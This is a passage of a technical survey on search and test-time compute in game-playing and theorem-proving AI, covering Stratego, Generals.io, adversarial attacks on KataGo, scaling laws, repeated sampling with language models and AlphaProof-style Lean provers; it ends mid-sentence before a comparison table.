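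DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and ranked third there. That was weaker evidence than it seemed. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had already left Gravon and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. Their own program, Ataraxos, brought search back:

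| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search during play | No | Yes, about 1.3 seconds per move |
| Demonstration games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |
| Match against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player | None | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |

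Ataraxos trains a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the play so far, instead of listing every possible arrangement. The network can learn this because self-play records the true arrangement. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements, plays out candidate moves in each with its own policy for both sides, and averages the value estimates at the end of these playouts. It then adjusts its policy for this one decision, in the same way as during training, and draws its move from the adjusted policy.

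Search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218 Elo, equivalent to scoring about two-thirds of the points against the version without search. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 points from search, although randomness in Stratego compresses rating gaps. The search also has to stay close to the trained policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from that policy, the rating fell to 1,733, well below its level without search, because the search exploited quirks of its simulated opponent that other opponents did not share.

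Most of Ataraxos's strength therefore seems to come from training. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side, the policy without search won matches against three of the four top-ranked players. It beat Niemeijer 26 games to 21 with 3 draws, and with search it then beat him 31 to 14 with 5 draws. We don't know by how much Ataraxos would beat DeepNash, because DeepMind told Ataraxos's developers that DeepNash's code no longer runs.

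### A real-time game with plain self-play

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two armies spread across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it, and each turn lasts half a second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that uses no search and no human games. It trains by playing against the current version of itself, and receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A *policy-gradient* method then makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy.

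An untrained agent that moves at random almost never finds a base 17 or more steps away, so it would rarely receive any reward. The developers therefore placed the bases two to six steps apart at first and widened the gap in five stages. They also trained only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most from expectations. In play, they used a running average of the network's weights, which played better than the latest weights.

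After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent came first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder, winning 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Half-second turns may favour a machine, but the agent also seems to reason about what it can't see. After first contact with the enemy, one part of its network focused on the 3 × 3 block containing the hidden base on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess.

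This agent shows that superhuman play in at least one such game requires neither tree search nor an explicit model of hidden information. But it depended on fast practice, using a simulator that can run more than 40 million turns per second on one GPU. Ataraxos also relied on a specially written simulator.

### Opponents that self-play does not prepare for

Go has known rules and no hidden information, yet superhuman Go programs turned out to have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. The attacker started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and later stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, it used KataGo's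 network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second attacker, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won every game against KataGo without search and 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. With ten million simulations, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

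The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It wins only by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

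KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions of this kind. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 simulations per move, but after further training it won 47% against the same network with 4,096. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. In each case, they trained an attacker against the defended program:

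| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, KataGo version of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | 42% |
| A transformer network in place of the usual image-recognition type | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. An attacker trained with less than 5% of the second defender's computation won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. However, each defender stopped the versions of the trick it had practised against but failed against new ones, which differed in details such as the size of the ring. Human players find these versions about equally easy to handle.

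Since a different type of network has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, though they have not proved it. Copies of the same program rarely build or attack large rings. If the program learns a way of judging whether stones are safe that works in ordinary games but fails on rings, self-play may never correct it. Search helps only partly, because it relies on the same faulty judgement unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

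Match results can hide such differences. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them, although the paper tested each defence only once. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training methods like DeepNash's, which aim for an equilibrium, might find and remove such weaknesses. Games against people are a weak test of whether they do. Niemeijer had only 20 games in which to look for a flaw in Ataraxos. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited its weaknesses before their attackers did.

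## How much training and test-time computation can replace each other

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a network for longer, or train it less and use more search during play. AlphaGo Zero's results don't show which produces the stronger player. To measure how much search can replace a given amount of training, researchers have to compare hundreds of programs with different amounts of each, which is practical only in small games.

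### An exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero programs on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks were so small that all the training took about 500 GPU-hours. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing about 700 million games between them. The best snapshots played as well as MoHex, and Jones took this as a sign of perfect play.

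On every board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training stayed near random play at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, ten times as much training added 500 Elo points. Doubling it added about 150, enough to win roughly 70% of games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and curves fitted to the smaller boards predicted the results on larger ones.

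All these programs searched 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search on the 9 × 9 board between 1 and 512 positions, and fitted this relationship:

log₁₀(test) = −1.2 · log₁₀(train) + 0.004 · Elo + 29

Both amounts of compute are in arithmetic operations, and Elo is measured relative to perfect play, so it is zero or negative. A program with an Elo of −500 would score about 5% against a perfect player. By the formula, a program trained with 10¹⁵ operations needs 10⁹ operations of search to reach that level, while one trained with 10¹⁶ needs 10^7.8, or about 63 million. Ten times as much training therefore cuts the search to about a sixteenth (Jones rounds the saving to a factor of 15).

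Whether more training or more search takes less total computation depends on how much the program will play. The extra training in this example takes 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and saves about 9.4 × 10⁸ on each search, so it reduces the total only after nearly ten million searches. Training can also replace only so much search, because a search must include at least one position.

Jones was surprised that test-time compute could so easily substitute for training compute, having thought of it as much cheaper. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. Most of what a model learns in training is therefore irrelevant to any single move. This explanation fits the results, but Jones did not test it separately.

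### Other games, and play without search

The slope varies between studies. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) covers Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. If playing strength grows as compute to the power α, ten times as much compute adds 400α Elo points. Neumann and Gros measured α at 0.55 in both games and calculated that Jones's results imply about 1.3 for Hex. They don't know why the values differ. The cause could be the games or the networks, since they kept network depth fixed and Jones did not.

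They also found that the best network size grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.62, and that the most efficient training runs stopped long before the program had finished improving. If the network-size trend extends to Go and chess, which nobody has checked, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks that were too small for their training budgets.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied agents that don't search. The agents played Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. Both games have only one player, so the researchers computed Elo ratings by running two agents on the same levels and counting the one with the higher score as the winner.

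| Game | Search | Elo gained from 10 times the training compute | Expected score after doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Yes | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four | Yes | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | Yes | 220 | 59% |
| Starpilot | No | 241 | 60% |
| Craftax | No | 224 | 60% |

The ratings in the last two rows measure something different from head-to-head strength, so their closeness to the board games may be a coincidence. Zheng and colleagues used their curves to plan much larger runs. The results were about 80 points below the forecast in both games, but the Craftax agent still scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with the previous published best of 20.6%.

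In Craftax, a small network also briefly overtook a larger one as training increased. The agents had learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting. Zheng and colleagues think a small network can swap one skill for another without more capacity, and that it benefits from seeing more of the game for the same compute. Because of such effects, they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

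In chess, training can replace much of the search done during play. In 2024, DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games, which the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated. Without looking ahead, the network reached a blitz rating of nearly 2,900 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But Stockfish had used search to produce the evaluations, so the computation moved from playing to preparing the training data.

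### What repeated attempts can buy

Language models can spend test-time compute on repeated attempts instead of a tree. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, p is 0.01. One hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts give over 99.9%.

The formula is less accurate for averages over a benchmark. Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 0.02 on each attempt and can't solve the rest. Its average success rate is also 0.01, but pass@k never rises above 50%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates pass@k, so they model the spread of difficulty instead. Once a model has solved the easy problems, each further one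 often takes exponentially more attempts, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

Planning for repeated attempts can change how a developer should train a model. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, so one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 100 attempts by a model with 700 million. Roberts and colleagues fitted curves to 106 small models and found that, with a fixed amount of compute for attempts, it was best to train a smaller model on much more text than the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. They confirmed this by training such models, but all of them had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to the largest models.

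A user still has to pick out a correct attempt, and if one in 100 is right, a random pick succeeds only 1% of the time. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the final accuracy as a product:

P(correct answer) = P(at least one attempt is correct) × P(choosing a correct one, if there is one)

If a model has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct attempt and a 50% chance of then choosing it, its accuracy is about 32%. For formal proofs, the proof checker Lean brings the chance of choosing a correct attempt close to 100%. Without such a checker, most of the gain from making more attempts can disappear, and a faulty checker can select convincing errors. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests of general-purpose agents, voting and two methods in which the model judged its own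 attempts all scored below pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Training with reinforcement learning can reduce the need for repeated attempts, but it sometimes makes a model less likely to solve a problem when it gets many attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, most often found that training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. As a hypothetical example, if training changes a model's chances of solving two problems from 0.3 and 0.005 to 0.6 and 0, average pass@1 rises from about 15% to 30%, while pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. In their experiments, the trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised both pass@1, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024, from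 34% to 51%.

### Longer reasoning, voting and guided search

The simplest way to use more computation on one attempt is to let the model reason for longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude way to force this. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds "Wait", which often makes the model recheck its work. Accuracy rose as the researchers repeated this, up to a point. Within one attempt, later steps can build on or correct earlier ones, which separate attempts can't do. However, *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) cites findings that longer chains of thought often lower accuracy.

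Voting takes several separate attempts and returns the most common answer. It needs no verifier, and the attempts can run at the same time. It works well if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its errors are spread across many different answers. If the right answer appears 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30%, more votes make voting more likely to return that wrong answer. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it doesn't suit proofs or essays.

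Guided search is closer to AlphaZero. In beam search, the model writes the next step of several partial solutions, a second model scores them, and only the best ones continue. The scoring model serves as the value function. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model guided this way was about as accurate on three sets of mathematics problems as a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Unlike the rules of chess, the scoring model can be wrong about a step, which causes the search to discard good solutions early.

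No method is best for everything. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the best use of a fixed budget depends on how hard the problem is. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on 350 tasks and charged for every call to a model, including those that judged answers. They also asked whether a cheap model with extra compute could replace an expensive one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, answering once. The best of the five cheap models was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

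| Tasks | Opus 5.5, once | Flash, once | Flash, several candidates and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 95.0% ($0.103) | 76.7% ($0.051) | 86.7% ($0.176) |
| Competitive programming | 93.0% ($0.028) | 99.0% ($0.013) | 96.0% ($0.077) |
| Tasks in everyday apps | 92.5% ($0.097) | 48.7% ($0.020) | 50.6% ($0.026) |
| Work on a computer's command line | 43.3% ($1.930) | 10.0% ($0.307) | 10.0% ($0.438) |

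The figures in brackets are average costs per task. In the last two rows, the model wrote four plans but carried out only one, because actions in an app can't easily be undone. In mathematics, the extra compute closed about half the gap between the two models, but it made the cheap model cost more than the expensive one. In programming, the cheap model was already better with a single answer. The mathematics set had only 60 problems and each model tried each method once, so small differences in those results mean little.

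How a program was chosen mattered as much as the number of attempts. From the same sets of three programs, submitting the one that passed the most example tests gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while asking the model to judge gave 376. In 61 cases, the model returned no usable choice even though the first available program was correct. Submitting that program in those cases would have moved the average accuracy of the model's judging from 8.6 percentage points below answering once to 3.6 points above it.

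### Test-time search in 17 simulated tasks

Systems other than language models also usually get a single attempt. In *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies*, Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues (2025) chose 17 tasks on which existing methods did poorly. In 13, robots fetch packages in a warehouse without colliding. Two involve connecting points on a circuit board with paths that don't cross, and two are battles from the video game *StarCraft*. In each task, several agents have to cooperate although none of them sees everything.

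They first trained the policies until they stopped improving, so more training of the same kind would not have helped. Then they allowed 30 seconds on each new problem, with 64 attempts running in parallel, and compared four ways of using the time:

- *Sampling* draws random actions from the policy and keeps the best attempt.
- *Tree search* extends promising partial solutions and plays each one out to see how well it ends.
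- *Fine-tuning* continues to train the policy on the one problem at hand, a form of test-time training.
- *COMPASS* prepares a whole family of related policies in an extra round of training, then searches for the member that does best on this problem.

COMPASS was the best overall. Compared with a single attempt by the strongest policy, the best search improved results by 45% on average, with gains ranging from 9.5% to 126% across tasks. Fine-tuning did worse than plain sampling in the 30-second test, because each update takes time that could be used for more attempts. With 300 seconds, fine-tuning clearly beat sampling only when it could run at least 64 attempts in parallel.

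These results are good evidence that search can help outside board games and mathematics, at least in simulation, but they depend on favourable conditions. The system could restart the same problem any number of times, and it scored each attempt with the true reward, so choosing the best one was trivial. Chalumeau and colleagues argue that train scheduling and circuit design offer similar conditions, because their simulators are fast and accurate. A robot in a real warehouse can't try a delivery 64 times and keep the best attempt. Some of the gain also came from the extra training that COMPASS needs, not only from the 30 seconds of search.

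### Returns to reinforcement learning in language models

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with reinforcement-learning compute in one chart and with test-time compute in the other. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that people often misread such charts as showing steady progress.

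In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares how quickly accuracy rises with each kind of compute. Using 100 times as much test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

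For o1 and o3, ten times as much reinforcement learning had the same effect as about three times as much test-time compute, compared with fifteen times as much in Hex. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Jones trained each network from scratch, whereas o1 and o3 had already learned a great deal from text. But they differ enough that a developer can't apply the rate from one system to another.

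Later experiments give a more detailed picture. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model makes 90% of the possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. After that, further training of the same kind adds almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run predicted the result at 100,000 well.

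Several changes can raise the ceiling. With one training method, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a much higher ceiling than an 8-billion-parameter one and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to better final results. In that case, more test-time compute made further training worthwhile rather than replacing it.

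### Is scaling reinforcement learning too expensive?

Ord argues that the early gains seemed to need little extra compute only because laboratories started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as the original training on text, increasing it tenfold raised the total by only about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. One reason Ord gives for the poor returns is that a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may get a single score for thousands of tokens of reasoning.

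In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before further scaling became impractical. After that, most progress would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money each time someone uses the model. Reinforcement learning would still have mattered, because it taught models to use long chains of thought well. In one comparison of two Anthropic models, the chains became about 30 times longer, and Ord attributes most of the improvement to the extra length.

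Ord estimates that a gain like the one between successive GPT models, up to GPT-4, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate assumes that such a gain requires 100 times as much training on text, and that matching this at test time takes about 1,000 times as much compute. Jones is one of the two sources for the second figure, but Jones's fitted rate gives about 250. Using 250 lowers the estimate from a million to about 63,000, which is still impractical but is a large change from revising one assumption. Jones's rate also comes from reinforcement learning on a board game, so it is a weak guide to the value of training on text.

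Other critics reply that laboratories have no reason to keep enlarging an inefficient method when they could improve it. The results of Khatri and colleagues support this, since better recipes and larger models changed both the performance ceiling and the speed of learning. The same results partly support Ord, because adding compute without changing the recipe or model eventually brought very little improvement. Ord's figures come mainly from OpenAI's charts for one contest, and the company did not say how much compute the runs used in absolute terms.

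Extra training can also be worthwhile when the returns are poor, because it is done once but can reduce the reasoning needed for every answer. For example, ten times as much reinforcement learning might let a model reach the same accuracy with a third of the reasoning. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports that on some benchmarks an ordinary model would have needed ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size. Models have improved greatly since Ord wrote, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but their developers have disclosed too little to show how much of this progress came from more reinforcement learning, better methods or longer reasoning.

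## Searching for formal proofs: AlphaProof and its successors

AlphaProof is the most direct attempt to apply AlphaZero's method outside board games. DeepMind announced it in July 2024 and described it fully in *Nature* in November 2025. Lean takes the place of the game's rules, while the network, the search and the training loop keep much the same roles. The provers that have since outperformed AlphaProof still depend on Lean, but many do not use tree search.

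### A proof as a game

In Lean, the remaining *goals* and the known hypotheses are the position, and each tactic, written as text, is a move. Take the claim that for any whole numbers a and b, if a = b then b = a. Two moves prove it:

1. `intro a b h` names the two numbers and the assumption. The hypotheses now include h, which is the equation a = b, and the goal shrinks to b = a.
2. `exact h.symm` turns h around and offers the result as a proof. It matches the goal, so no goals remain.

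Playing `exact h` as the second move would be illegal. Lean would return an error because the two sides of `h` are in the wrong order. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the actual second move as its example of a minimal Lean proof. After the last move, the kernel checks the finished proof.

AlphaProof sometimes needs only two moves for much harder problems. One problem from the 2020 Olympiad asks for a proof that

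(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1

whenever a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. In the proof that Hubert and colleagues published, the first tactic applies a weighted version of the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. This shows that the product of powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d², so the variables disappear from the exponents. The second tactic calls an automatic procedure for inequalities and gives it hints about which facts to combine.

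A prover has no opponent, but it has far more possible moves than a chess player, because a tactic can mention any formula or any theorem in the library. AlphaProof can't list them all, so its network generates six candidate tactics for a position, and more if the search keeps returning there. Otherwise the search chooses what to explore much as AlphaZero does.

### When one move leaves two goals

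A prover can use induction to show that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every n. This tactic replaces the goal with two new ones: that the formula holds for n = 0, and that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The first goal is trivial, but proving it alone does not prove the formula.

Unlike a chess move, which leads to one new position, this move leads to two goals, and the prover has to prove both. AlphaProof gives such a pair the value of its harder goal, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the developer Julian Schrittwieser. For example, if a position's value is minus the number of steps still needed, and the two goals need 2 and 9 steps, the pair is worth −9. If the search used the average instead, an easy first goal could make the pair look acceptable even when the second was hopeless. The rule has the same effect as an imaginary opponent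 who always makes the prover face the harder goal.

### Practice on 80 million statements

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the current goals as input and outputs candidate tactics and a value. Hubert and colleagues first trained it on 300 billion tokens, then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Each example pairs a position with the tactic that the library's proof uses there.

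DeepMind produced AlphaProof's 80 million practice statements by fine-tuning its Gemini language model to translate ordinary problems. Each problem yielded about 80 statements on average.

A wrong translation can still be useful practice. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive number x, and the translation omits the word "positive". The new statement is false, but AlphaProof can practice finding counterexamples by disproving it with x = −1, and Lean can check a disproof as reliably as a proof. If the mistake produces a different true statement, AlphaProof can practice by proving it. A faithful translation matters much more when someone wants the answer to the original question.

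During training, AlphaProof looks for a disproof in half of its attempts and for a proof in the rest. When Lean accepts a proof or disproof, the network learns to suggest the tactics in it, and the loop continues as in AlphaZero.

Self-play supplies AlphaZero with opponents of about its own strength, but nothing in Lean adjusts the difficulty automatically. AlphaProof therefore keeps a record of its results on each statement and uses it to decide what to practise:

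| Result so far | Weight in choosing the next problem |
|---|---|
| Solved in some attempts but not reliably | 1 |
| Neither proved nor disproved | 0.1 |
| Proved reliably | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The first search on a statement runs 250 simulations. Each failure raises the allowance by 17%, so a statement reaches the limit of 16,000 simulations after 27 failures.

### Learning from variants of one hard problem

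A search can run for hours without finding a proof if the network never suggests the right idea. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses *test-time reinforcement learning*, its version of test-time training. It generates up to millions of problems related to a single target and runs the training loop on them. The network gradually specialises in this kind of problem, and AlphaProof keeps attempting the original problem until it finds a proof or runs out of computing time.

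AlphaProof might, for example, first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit, according to an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli reported by Rute (2024). These variants give it rewards to learn from when the original problem gives none. The Generals.io agent had a similar difficulty, which its developers solved by placing the bases close together at first. TTT-Discover, a later system, also trains on the problem at hand, but it works on problems with a numerical score.

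Hubert and colleagues give the share of problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and the last two columns include training on variants:

| Problems | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days, with variants | 500 TPU-days, with variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
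| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

The Putnam is a North American competition for undergraduates. The linear algebra results are the best evidence that the variants help. Searching 360 times as long, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, raised the result by only 0.2 percentage points, while the next step, which used the variants, added 11. But that step also used 100 times as much computation as the 12-hour search, so the table doesn't show how much the variants contributed on their own. To measure that, researchers would have to run the ordinary search for 50 TPU-days too.

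Combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, improved least among the olympiad subjects. Its success rate rose only from 11.2% to 20.3% with 360,000 times as much computation. Lean checks combinatorial proofs as strictly as proofs in other subjects, so a perfect verifier was not enough to make the method work equally well across mathematics.

### Silver-medal level at the 2024 Olympiad

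DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the 2024 Olympiad together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

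The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions by the contest's rules. Each of the four solutions earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42. A gold medal required 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

The programs worked under different conditions from the contestants. Students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the programs could not fail because of a translation error.

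Lean can check a proof that an answer is right, but some problems ask the solver to find the answer first, such as all functions with a certain property. According to a passage of the *Nature* paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a Lean community thread started by Wieser (2025), DeepMind used Gemini 1.5 Pro to propose hundreds of candidates for each such problem. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and it could run Python code. Four of the six problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. The correct answer was among the candidates for all four, including the problem that AlphaProof then failed to prove.

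AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with an exact reasoning program. The reasoning program derives facts from a diagram, and the language model suggests extra points or lines when the given ones are not enough. For the 2024 problem, it suggested a point E that makes a right angle with two existing points. This revealed several pairs of similar triangles, and the system finished 19 seconds after it received the formal problem. AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first AlphaGeometry.

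*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) reports that that first version learned from more than 100 million computer-generated problems. The second used about ten times as much synthetic data. Like AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry 2 uses search and exact checking, but its language model learned from generated examples instead of rewards. A quarter of the points at the Olympiad came from this somewhat different method.

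Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the result took several days of computing. They also leave AlphaProof's limits on other kinds of difficult problems to future work, according to Nature Asia (2025). A smaller problem is that one of the published proofs failed when a member of the Lean forum tried to run it, because Lean's developers had since changed a tactic it used. The proof still works in the older version, but unlike the rules of chess, Lean and its library keep changing.

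### Writing whole proofs and planning with lemmas

According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), researchers had trained Lean provers by expert iteration before AlphaProof added a value network in the style of AlphaZero. Other provers, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, use a language model to write an entire proof before Lean checks it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved about 7% of PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* reports that it solved 47 problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each.

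Writing a long proof in one go is risky because a single mistake ruins it. Suppose a proof consists of ten lemmas, or intermediate results, and the model proves each one correctly half the time. An attempt at the whole proof then succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the program keeps those that pass, it needs only about 20 attempts at single lemmas. The hard part is choosing lemmas that are true and together imply the theorem.

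ByteDance's Seed-Prover uses lemmas to build proofs and solved 331 PutnamBench problems. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, learned during training to call Lean and other tools while working on a proof. It had solved 87.9% of PutnamBench by December 2025, while AlphaProof had solved 56.1% with 500 TPU-days per problem, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*. The two systems used different hardware and amounts of computation, so the scores are not a direct comparison of the methods.

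Harmonic's Aristotle kept a search over Lean steps and added a language model that plans lemmas in ordinary mathematical prose. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, uses several agents. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam, eight of them within the exam time. The proof of the first problem has 652 lines and 23 theorems and took 110 minutes, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

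DeepMind's own successor, AlphaProof Nexus, uses the original AlphaProof as a tool. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes how the system keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps in the proof. Agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches and can call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes the final check.

By August 2026, PutnamBench had no unsolved problems left. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's program, Aleph, solved all 672. The average proof contained 18 lemmas, required 2,538 calls to Lean, took about six hours, and cost about $74. Aleph also identified 28 formal problems that did not match the English originals, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted its corrections.

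### General models in a simple loop

Most of these systems use a workflow that people designed for proving theorems. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a strong general-purpose language model needs one. Their program, h1, lets the model edit a Lean file, shows it the errors after each edit and offers tools for searching Mathlib. If the model submits a proof that fails the final check, the next round includes a summary of what worked and what didn't. The model decides whether to plan, split the problem into lemmas or start again.

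The table compares h1 with specialised systems. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for PutnamBench and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest, with one run per problem:
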